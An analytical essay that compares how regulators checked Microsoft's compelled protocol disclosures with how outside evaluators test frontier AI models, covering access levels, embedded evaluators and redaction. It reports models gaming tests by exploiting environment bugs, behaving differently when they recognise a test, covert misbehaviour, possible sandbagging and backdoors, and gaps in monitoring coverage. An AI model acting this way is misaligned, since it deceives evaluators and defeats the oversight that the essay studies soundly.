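# Verifying Compelled Technical Disclosure: Lessons from Antitrust for Outside Evaluation of AI Models

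## Disclosure orders and outside testing of AI models

A disclosure order is a binding decision, judgment or settlement that requires a firm to hand over technical information or open a connection to its products. Competition authorities, which enforce antitrust law, have issued such orders against dominant software companies whose rivals could not make their products work with the dominant company's. The authority must then check whether the firm has handed over everything the order requires and whether anyone can use it. Outside testers of AI models face a similar difficulty because they depend on the developer for the model, for many of the facts about it, and sometimes for permission to publish.

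Two cases against Microsoft, one American and one European, concerned the messages that office computers send each other. Understanding the cases requires a little technical background.

### Interfaces, protocols and specifications

Suppose an office worker switches on a PC and types a name and password. The PC cannot check by itself whether she may open the company's files, so it sends a login request to a server, a more powerful computer that many PCs share. The server checks her identity and then which files she may open. For this to work, the software on the two machines has to follow the same rules about what a request looks like, what reply comes back and what happens when the password is wrong. Such a set of rules for messages between programs on different computers is called a protocol. An interface, or API (application programming interface), is the set of calls through which one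 program uses another, as when a word processor calls the operating system to save a file.

Programmers distinguish a specification from its implementation. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24.03.2004* (2004) defined a specification as a description of what a software product must achieve, and an implementation as the code that will run on the computer. A specification for logging in to a server might give the position of the user's name in the request, the form of the password check and the possible replies. Two companies could each write a server program from it. Their source code (the human-readable text that programmers write) would differ, and one program might be faster or more secure, but a PC could log in to either. A firm can therefore share the specification and keep its own code secret.

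A rival without the specification can try to reverse-engineer it from the finished product. The Commission noted that this can be very expensive and slow for a large program, and that there may also be technical barriers.

A server that cannot complete the login is useless to an office full of Windows PCs, however good it is otherwise, and Microsoft's share of PC operating systems was well above 90% at the time of the European decision. A firm in that position can extend its dominance from PCs into servers by keeping the rules for connecting them to itself, which gives an authority a reason to step in. But there is also a serious case against intervening. *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009) points out that US antitrust law normally presumes a right to refuse to deal. One reason is that forced sharing turns courts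 into planners, who must set the price and terms of a bargain that neither side struck freely. Courts must also set the quality of what is shared, which caused much of the trouble in the Microsoft cases.

### The two Microsoft orders

The American case began in 1998, when the federal government and twenty states sued Microsoft, largely over its treatment of the Netscape web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java technologies. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems, but threw out an order to break up the company. The government and some of the states then settled, while other states held out for more. In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement and entered a nearly identical judgment for the holdouts. Section III.E, as Page and Childers quote it, required Microsoft to "make available",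 on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", "any Communications Protocol" that Windows on a user's PC contained and used to communicate "natively", without added software, with a Microsoft server product.

No court had found that Microsoft broke the law by withholding protocols. The government expected computing to move onto networks, and wanted to keep server software open so that a competitor to Windows might develop there. Page and Childers blame many of the later enforcement problems on this goal, because the disclosure provision had to serve future firms whose needs were unknown.

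Section III.E also names protocols but not documents. The duty to describe the protocols came from the words "for use". The US Department of Justice explained the settlement in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation; Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2001), reasoning that a licence to use a protocol had to come with "sufficient disclosure" for the licensee to exploit all of its functions. How much is sufficient depends on what counts as a protocol. The Department's *(Redlined Version) Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* defines the term to cover the "format, semantics, timing, sequencing, and error control" of messages. For the login, that means the layout of the request, the meaning of each part, how long the PC waits, which message comes first, and what both machines do when something fails.

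The European case began in December 1998 with a complaint from Sun, a maker of server software, which alleged that Microsoft was withholding information that rival servers needed to work fully with Windows PCs. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding this information and by tying its media player to Windows, and fined it about €497 million. The Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to supply "Interoperability Information", defined as "the complete and accurate specifications for all the Protocols" that Windows work group servers used for certain services. Work group servers are the fairly cheap machines that handle an office's shared files, printers and user accounts. Microsoft did not have to give up source code, because the Commission thought rivals could build compatible products without it. It had to keep the specifications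 up to date and supply those for a new product by the time outside customers received a test version.

The American order covered traffic between a PC and a server for any service. The European order covered only file, print and user-administration services, but it also covered messages between servers.

In the American case, Microsoft partly controlled what the order covered. The Department of Justice explained that Microsoft would not have to license a new protocol if it shipped the code with its server software and left it out of Windows on the PC. The proposed judgment also let Microsoft decide "in its sole discretion" which code made up a Windows product. An outsider therefore could not tell what the order covered without knowing how Microsoft had chosen to package its software.

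### Four questions about a disclosure

Page and Childers report that when Kollar-Kotelly extended the American judgments in January 2008, she judged Microsoft's documents by whether they were "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable". Each of those three adjectives raises a separate question, and the government's explanation of section III.E raises a fourth.

- Is the disclosure complete? Nothing that falls within the order is missing. If Windows sends a special message when a password has expired, and the documents leave it out, the disclosure is incomplete even if every page of it is true.
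- Is it accurate? The description matches the behaviour of the running software. A wrong length for one field in the login request may be enough to make every login fail.
- Is it usable? A competent outsider can do the intended work with what the firm supplied. For APIs, the proposed judgment set the bar at what "a person of ordinary skill in the art" requires, in the detail that Microsoft customarily gave developers.
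- Is it on a par with what the firm gives itself? The Department of Justice expected Windows to "behave identically" towards a Microsoft server and a rival server that had fully implemented the protocols. One of its examples was Kerberos, a security standard for proving identity over a network: rival servers were to work with the Windows version of it in the same manner as Microsoft's own.

A disclosure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Thousands of correct pages may still be unusable if nobody can tell which ones are relevant to a login. A complete and accurate specification fails on parity if a rival receives it a year after Microsoft's own server team had the same information.

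How strictly to apply the questions is disputed. Page and Childers object that the judge's standard came close to demanding perfection, because in practice the plaintiffs' engineers had to find no technical issues when they tested the documents. No firm waits for that before releasing a developer's kit. They would judge compliance by how well Microsoft responded to the needs of real developers. This seems right for usability, since developers know best what is holding them up. It works less well for completeness, because a developer is unlikely to complain that the documents omit a feature he has never heard of.

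In every case of compelled disclosure, only the firm knows what exists, so an outsider needs something to compare the disclosure with in order to find an omission. A list of forty login messages looks the same whether the software uses forty or forty-one. In the European case, Microsoft's files did not contain a finished set of specifications that could serve as the comparison, and the Commission recognised that Microsoft would have to write them. Authorities looked for other points of comparison. They had experts read the documents, had engineers build software from them, and checked them against Windows as it ran.

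### What outside evaluators of AI models do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests such a model or checks the developer's claims about its safety. External evaluators include the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of their work is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack, but they sometimes examine a company's arguments too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations.

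An evaluator can reach an unwelcome verdict. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a survey about use of the model gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

But the evaluator works largely with what the developer provides. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, along with a setup guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, roughly the length of software task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the test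 environment or using forbidden shortcuts, that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270, far outside the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR did not regard any of its figures as robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its view of the model's misbehaviour also relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had reported. The information OpenAI provided may well have been true and fairly chosen, but METR could not independently check what had been left out. OpenAI also had to approve the text. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to mistake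 the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

The four questions carry over fairly directly. An evaluator wants to know whether the developer has shown every relevant model and incident, whether it has described them truthfully, whether the access permits the tests that matter, and whether the company's own safety staff can do things the evaluator cannot. The first question, completeness, is again the hardest. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses earlier versions internally. Even a faultless test of the final version can miss those risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding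 of its systems and its own, and it has begun to give METR staff access similar to that of its employees.

Completeness also requires a definition of what the developer must disclose, and evaluators have none as precise as section III.E. The closest equivalent may be the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They want evaluators to examine the systems themselves, significant incidents of real-world harm, and the companies' practices in training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. Because this is a list of topics, a developer could satisfy it by disclosing a lot or a little about each. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding evaluation work while there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

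### Where the two situations differ

A Microsoft rival building a server knows that something is wrong when the server rejects a valid login, and has a financial reason to complain. An evaluator looking for faults in a model gets no such signal when they find no dangerous capability. The model may have none, or the access may have been too limited to bring it out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call the second outcome a false negative and argue that deeper access would make it rarer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which at least gives them something definite to test.

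The difference in purpose also changes what the outsider needs. A rival needed only a specification that fixed the right response to every input, from which it could write its own code. Nobody can write such a specification for a frontier model, and the developer's account of how the model behaves is often the claim in doubt. The evaluator therefore needs access to the running model and, for some tests, to its internals.

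Models also change faster than protocols did. Microsoft released Windows 95 in August 1995, Windows 98 in June 1998, Windows 2000 in February 2000 and Windows XP in October 2001, each a year or more after its first test version, according to the Commission's dates. Old protocols stayed in use because customers kept their old machines, and the Commission extended its order to products that Microsoft no longer sold but still supported. Verification could therefore take years and still be worth finishing, as in the American case, where the judge was dealing in 2008 with a five-year delay in satisfactory documentation. External evaluators of AI models typically get days rather than weeks for testing, according to Charnock and colleagues, and what they learn about one version may not hold for the next. Charnock and colleagues also argue for stable access to models that newer ones have replaced,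 so that others can repeat the tests.

Finally, access to a model can itself be dangerous. An outsider who learns the rules of Microsoft's login mostly threatens the company's sales. Charnock and colleagues describe much worse risks for AI, where a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that never refuses requests to help with a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around the safeguards. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal details of its design. Since at least 2023, researchers have explored structured access as a compromise, which gives outsiders controlled access to a model without handing over the model itself. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked for the minimum access that outside research needs and found that it varied greatly between research areas.

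A developer may have good security reasons for withholding something, but an outsider will struggle to tell them from reasons that are merely convenient. The American settlement also had a narrow security exception. As the Department of Justice explained, Microsoft could withhold the keys and tokens of a particular customer's Kerberos installation, but not any capability built into the Windows version of Kerberos. That distinction is much harder to make for a frontier model, because the dangerous capability is often what the evaluator is trying to test.

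## What outside AI evaluators are given today

Developers and outside evaluators still mostly negotiate what the evaluators get to see. Until recently, evaluators often got only a few days of access to a nearly finished model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a handful of evaluators work inside the companies, on terms that vary considerably between evaluators.

### Model access, information and time

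In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed comparing such terms separately on what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has.

An evaluator with black-box access to a model can send it requests and read the replies, but she cannot see its inner workings. She may still get much more than a customer does. She may receive a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or checkpoints, which are copies saved at various points in training. She may see the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. She may also be able to switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies. Without these extras, she cannot tell from a refusal whether the model is capable of helping with, for example, a cyberattack.

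An evaluator with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, and the same request can produce different replies. If a model answers a particular request with working attack code once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who sends that request 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing the code.

Grey-box access exposes some of a model's internals. If the evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, she can estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. She may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples. If a model fails at hacking tasks at first but succeeds after a little fine-tuning, it had more ability than the first test showed.

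White-box access lets an evaluator see everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter its output), and train it towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs missed. Even white-box access can be provided as structured access, through an API or on the developer's premises.

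Evaluators also benefit from information about the model. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, so an evaluator who knows it can tell whether the model failed a question because it was told to avoid the subject. The developer's own test results are also useful, but the developer may share very little about them. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not check this without seeing those results.

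Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. They tie these levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box access, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chain of thought and a switch for classifiers | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | All activations and gradients, training towards custom goals, full access to classifiers |
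| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and data access | Full test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

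At AL1, an evaluator can discover dangerous capabilities, but learns little if she finds none. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to catch only obvious vulnerabilities and think it might suit minor updates or low-risk models. At AL2, the evaluator can train the model on the dangerous task, which gives her better reason to believe the model lacks the ability if it still fails. Charnock and colleagues think this level is "clearly within reach" for developers today. At AL3, she can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and read the full records of the company's own tests.

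More of one kind of access does not generally make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) is very hard to find from outside the model, even with the complete training data. Similarly, deep access is of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to work.

Charnock and colleagues based the three levels on public information, so they concede that the levels may not match what developers provide in private. They knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days or disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They also knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights.

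### How long evaluators get

Documented testing times fall well short even of AL1. Apollo Research lists its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, as lasting three days on a near-final version, with the chain of thought visible on two of them. Three days is less than a sixth of 20 business days. Citing Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a new model, Charnock and colleagues say external evaluators had one week to test the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere they say Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, so the numbers are approximate.

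According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. They fall back on public benchmarks and familiar prompts. An evaluator who discovers on the second day that the model is exploiting a bug in her test environment has little chance of repairing the test and starting again. Longer testing may force the developer to delay a release. It can also backfire if the developer keeps changing the model until the version under test no longer resembles the one it releases.

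Early copies of a model can ease the time pressure on evaluators, who can at least get their tests working before the final version arrives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, asked companies whether they had commissioned external tests before deployment, from whom, and on what risks. OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and reported that assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. But the survey relies on companies' own reports, and a list of respected testers is little evidence of how much each was able to do.

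Longer access is evidently possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with a four-week assessment window, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Release dates did not constrain this pilot in the same way, since it assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally.

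### The case for white-box access

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with AVERI in May 2026, bases its case for greater access on this problem. An evaluator with black-box access can read the chain of thought and count how often it mentions a test, but cannot easily find out whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, or whether the model suspected one without writing it down.

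Answering the first question takes an experiment. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's written reasoning as the model worked. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run this experiment, because she cannot edit the reasoning partway through.

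Answering the second question requires looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview using probes, small programs trained to detect a particular idea in those numbers. It found that the model recognized tests without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition it put into words. Probes can be wrong, so the higher figure is an estimate, but an outsider with only the written reasoning would have found recognition at about an eighth of that rate.

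Apollo Research therefore asks for, at a minimum, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and access to activations. Where a developer can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems sensible. But outsiders can demand equal access only for methods they know about, and Apollo knew about these because Anthropic had chosen to publish them.

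Apollo Research specializes in detecting deception by models and has an obvious professional interest in deeper access, but its results suggest that the problem is real. In its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but its outputs also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. Apollo Research therefore reported less confidence in the good result.

### Evaluators inside the company

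In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting "embedded" evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, and talk directly to staff. It also concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

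Anthropic started with six people from METR in October. They have company hardware and office space, and can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

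OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organizations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes its access as less than an employee's, though more than external evaluators have generally had.

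The details of the other three come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), in which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Publication and redaction | Who can end it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment by six staff with employee-like access | Unclear | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto, but it can require some redactions | Unclear | Anthropic, Boero, EconoTimes |
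| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice; six staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear before the four months are up | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned to follow | Unclear | OpenAI's general protocol on publication and disclosure periods | Unclear | Mowshowitz, OpenAI |
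| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may ask for redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | No rule on early termination in the published terms | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Goodfire publishes findings as the work progresses | Unclear | Mowshowitz |

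Two of the OpenAI pilots give evaluators clearly more time than a three-day test, as well as access to material that a tester of the final model would never see. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and read records of what the model did during training and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Transluce can review a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

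But OpenAI sets the limits of each assessment. It promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within a single training run. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives an unredacted version of Transluce's findings. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members, though it does not pay them or Transluce.

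These boundaries may already be causing problems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits could keep the team from reaching a definite answer.

Of the four pilots, Goodfire's comes closest to white-box work, since its researchers will study what happens inside the models. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public a weaker independent check than the other three pilots.

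The rules on publication also determine how much a reader can learn. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, given the risks of internal use.

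Redaction can limit what an evaluator publishes even when the evaluator has broad access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redaction was much less of a problem in the four-company pilot earlier that year, where METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no other redacted information had mattered to its conclusions. Such statements at least let readers tell the two cases apart.

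Readers and Parliament still cannot check the November conclusions. When the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to supply the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

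It is mostly unclear who could end these arrangements early. Even Transluce's detailed list of terms, which covers pay, staffing and disputes, has no rule on early termination. The companies entered the arrangements voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Nothing suggests that this has softened any findings so far, but a published rule against ending an assessment because of its results would remove the doubt.

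### What the evaluator cannot confirm

None of these terms lets the evaluator confirm that she has seen everything she should have. According to the descriptions of the OpenAI pilots, Apollo Research gets selected models and checkpoints, METR gets a selected training run, and Transluce gets a handful of models and "select" internal tests. The selection may be fair, but to judge that, an evaluator would need a list of all the models, runs and tests OpenAI chose from.

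Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the nonpublic material METR saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material helps to test the report's reasoning, but all of it came from Anthropic.

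Safeguards are even harder to evaluate because they depend on how a company operates as well as on its software. Apollo Research gives the example of whether a developer's monitors cover everywhere it uses a model. An evaluator can confirm that a monitor works on the system she is given. If the company also runs the model on another system without a monitor, she will find out only if someone tells her or her access happens to include that system.

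METR's staff at Anthropic are in the best position to make such a discovery, since people who can use a company's internal systems may find information that nobody thought to give them. The other evaluators depend more on requests. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, which should expose an outright refusal but will not reveal a model or an incident that Transluce never knew to ask about.

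## Expert reading of the documents

The European Commission received Microsoft's protocol documents in December 2004 and first assessed them by having experts read them. Until it fined Microsoft in July 2006, its case that the documents were inadequate rested largely on those experts' opinions. Reading turned out to be a much better way to show that the documents were inadequate than to confirm that they were adequate.

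### Three days with the documents

The Commission's technical consultants, OTR, had three days to review the documents and reported in June 2005. Microsoft disputed the findings in July, but in August it supplied a new version in PDF format because OTR had found some of the information hard to access. OTR read that version and reported again in September.

Four companies had meanwhile signed agreements that let their engineers inspect the documents for three days at a Microsoft facility. The Commission sent each of them the same written questions about how the inspection had worked, whether the specifications were complete and accurate, and whether Microsoft's prices reflected their value. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) sets out the results but omits the companies' names. A 2008 Commission decision names them as Sun,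 Oracle, Novell and IBM and gives the dates of their replies, which makes it easy to work out which company gave which answer.

All four companies were possible competitors, and Sun had made the original complaint, so they had an interest in finding fault. The Commission relied mainly on OTR and treated the companies' answers as confirmation. That seems reasonable, since the companies gave specific reasons that the Commission could check against OTR's reports.

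Microsoft later said the documents ran to more than 12,000 pages. If they were already that long in June 2005, one person working eight hours a day would have had to read 500 pages an hour to finish in three days. OTR almost certainly did not study every page, but it did not need to, because the worst faults appeared throughout the collection.

The readers also needed a standard for judging the documentation. The Commission took one from academic work on specifications and from the recommended practice of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. OTR compared Microsoft's descriptions with those that the Open Group, a standards organization, had published on a similar topic, and found the Open Group's much more helpful. It also noted that Microsoft had described CIFS, one of its own file-sharing protocols, to a higher standard. This made it harder for Microsoft to argue that the Commission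 was asking for something no company could produce.

### What was missing

The most serious gap concerned behaviours and dependencies. A behaviour is what a machine does when a message arrives, including any change that only shows up later. A dependency is something else in the system that the message relies on or affects. The IEEE practice calls for a description of how the software responds to every class of input, valid or invalid, in every situation. OTR could neither find this information nor infer it. For example, the documents had no diagrams connecting a protocol to the state of the servers using it. Oracle complained that the documents omitted when certain messages are sent and how two machines recover after a failure.

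The order of the messages was mostly missing too. OTR had to guess it from the names in the interface definitions, the files that list the calls one program can make to another. A reader could assume that an item with "REQUEST" in its name came before one with "REPLY", but the order was rarely that easy to guess.

Suppose the documents perfectly describe the layout of every message in an office login. A programmer can then write a server that recognizes a request, checks the password and sends back an acceptance or a refusal. But from the layouts alone, she does not know how many wrong passwords should lock the account, whether her server must tell the office's other servers about the lock, or how her server should respond if the connection to the PC drops halfway through. Her server might log people in correctly and still let a locked-out user in through another machine.

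The documents also don't give the sequence of the messages, which makes the programmer's task harder. Six messages can be arranged in 720 ways, and although common sense rules out most of them, a failed attempt may not reveal which step was wrong. The programmer could connect a PC to a real Windows server, watch what they send each other, and change one thing at a time. OTR thought a competitor would need to run a considerable number of these experiments, which amount to the reverse engineering that the disclosure order was supposed to make unnecessary. The Commission concluded that developing a fully compatible server from the documents alone was "virtually impossible".

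The other defects made the documents harder to use even where they contained the right facts:

- There was almost no introductory material. The documents explained that an interface called BackupKey carries backup copies of encryption keys between a PC and a server. They did not explain what the servers do with those copies, and offered only a digression on remote calls in general.
- Much of the necessary knowledge was elsewhere. The documents used programming methods without explaining what they did. Microsoft had also modified IPsec, a public standard for securing network traffic, but did not fully document the changes.
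- There was no revision history, and no explanation of which version of a protocol belonged to which version of Windows. An office with both old and new PCs needs a server that can deal with each of them.
- The documents were out of date. Sun and Oracle found that protocols for Windows Vista were generally missing, although Vista was already in widespread testing.

Microsoft answered that it had documented everything "on the wire", meaning the packets of data that travel between machines. It argued that documenting more would expose the internal workings of Windows. The difficulty is real, because a full account of what a server does can start to look like an account of how it does it. But the locked account shows why disclosure should not stop at the packets. The rule about wrong passwords affects what other machines see, even though no single packet contains it, and a rival can follow the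 rule without copying Microsoft's method of counting. The Commission also pointed out that its order never mentioned "on the wire" information. The order defined a protocol as a set of rules of "interconnection and interaction".

Some of Microsoft's other replies were weaker. It claimed to have explained the order of messages for the protocols that needed an explanation, but did not disclose how it decided which ones did.

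### The trustee and the second advisers

In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer science professor, as monitoring trustee, an independent expert who would help it check Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft had proposed him as one of four candidates, so his opinion carried more weight than that of a competitor or of consultants the Commission had picked alone.

Barrett was harsher than OTR. He found that programmers using the documents for a real project would be unable to continue, and called the material "totally unfit at this stage for its intended purpose". When the Commission formally accused Microsoft of non-compliance in December, it quoted him in a press release, republished under the Dutch title *Microsoft hangt een dagelijkse boete boven het hoofd bij niet-uitvoering besluit* (2005).

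Microsoft (2005) objected that neither the Commission nor the trustee had read its newest documents, which it had revised the week before in response to feedback only six days old. The Commission replied, in a statement carried by LawFuel in February 2006, that the documents had arrived on 26 December, after both the deadline and the accusation, and that by Microsoft's own account the changes dealt only with formatting. Microsoft's procedural point was fair, since an authority that accuses a firm of inadequate disclosure ought to read the latest version. But it mattered less once Barrett had read the revised documents and met Microsoft's engineers for two days in January. He found the documents slightly improved, with "nothing substantial" added.

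The Commission also hired TAEUS, a firm that specializes in reverse engineering and the valuation of intellectual property. The firm's verdict appears with Barrett's in another republished press release, *Kroes maant Microsoft opnieuw om te voldoen aan eisen Europese Commissie* (2006). TAEUS found parts of the documents "self-contradictory" and others "devoted to obsolete functionality". It concluded that Microsoft had written them mainly to maximize the page count while minimizing useful information. A reader can establish the first two criticisms by pointing to a passage. The last is about Microsoft's motives, and a company that had never written these rules down properly and was doing so in a hurry might also produce bad documentation. TAEUS's opinion wasn't fully independent of Barrett's, because the firm had analysed his earlier reports as well as the documents.

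Barrett and TAEUS both noticed that Microsoft seemed to expect users to find the mistakes, which it would then correct. Barrett accepted that some errors were unavoidable but thought Microsoft was responsible for supplying suitable documents in the first place. TAEUS compared this to a carmaker that supplies the missing wheels after a customer complains, and the customer then finds there is no engine. Each round of complaints takes up a rival's development time, and its developers cannot report a fault until they have got far enough to run into it.

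### Microsoft's defence

In its formal response, Microsoft (2006) began its case by saying that hundreds of employees and contractors had spent more than 30,000 hours writing over 12,000 pages. It had also offered licensees 500 hours of technical support.

These numbers make it hard to believe that Microsoft simply ignored the order, but the Commission had to judge the result rather than the effort. If nobody has written down when an account locks, another thousand pages about message layouts will not help, and may make the gap harder to spot. Support can fill some gaps, but 500 hours comes to two and a half minutes per page, and a developer has to know what to ask.

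The response also included expert evidence, like the Commission's. Five computer science professors from Britain and Germany had examined the documents for Microsoft and written a 49-page report. They concluded that the documents met current industry standards and that the information was complete and accurate "to the extent that this can be reasonably achieved".

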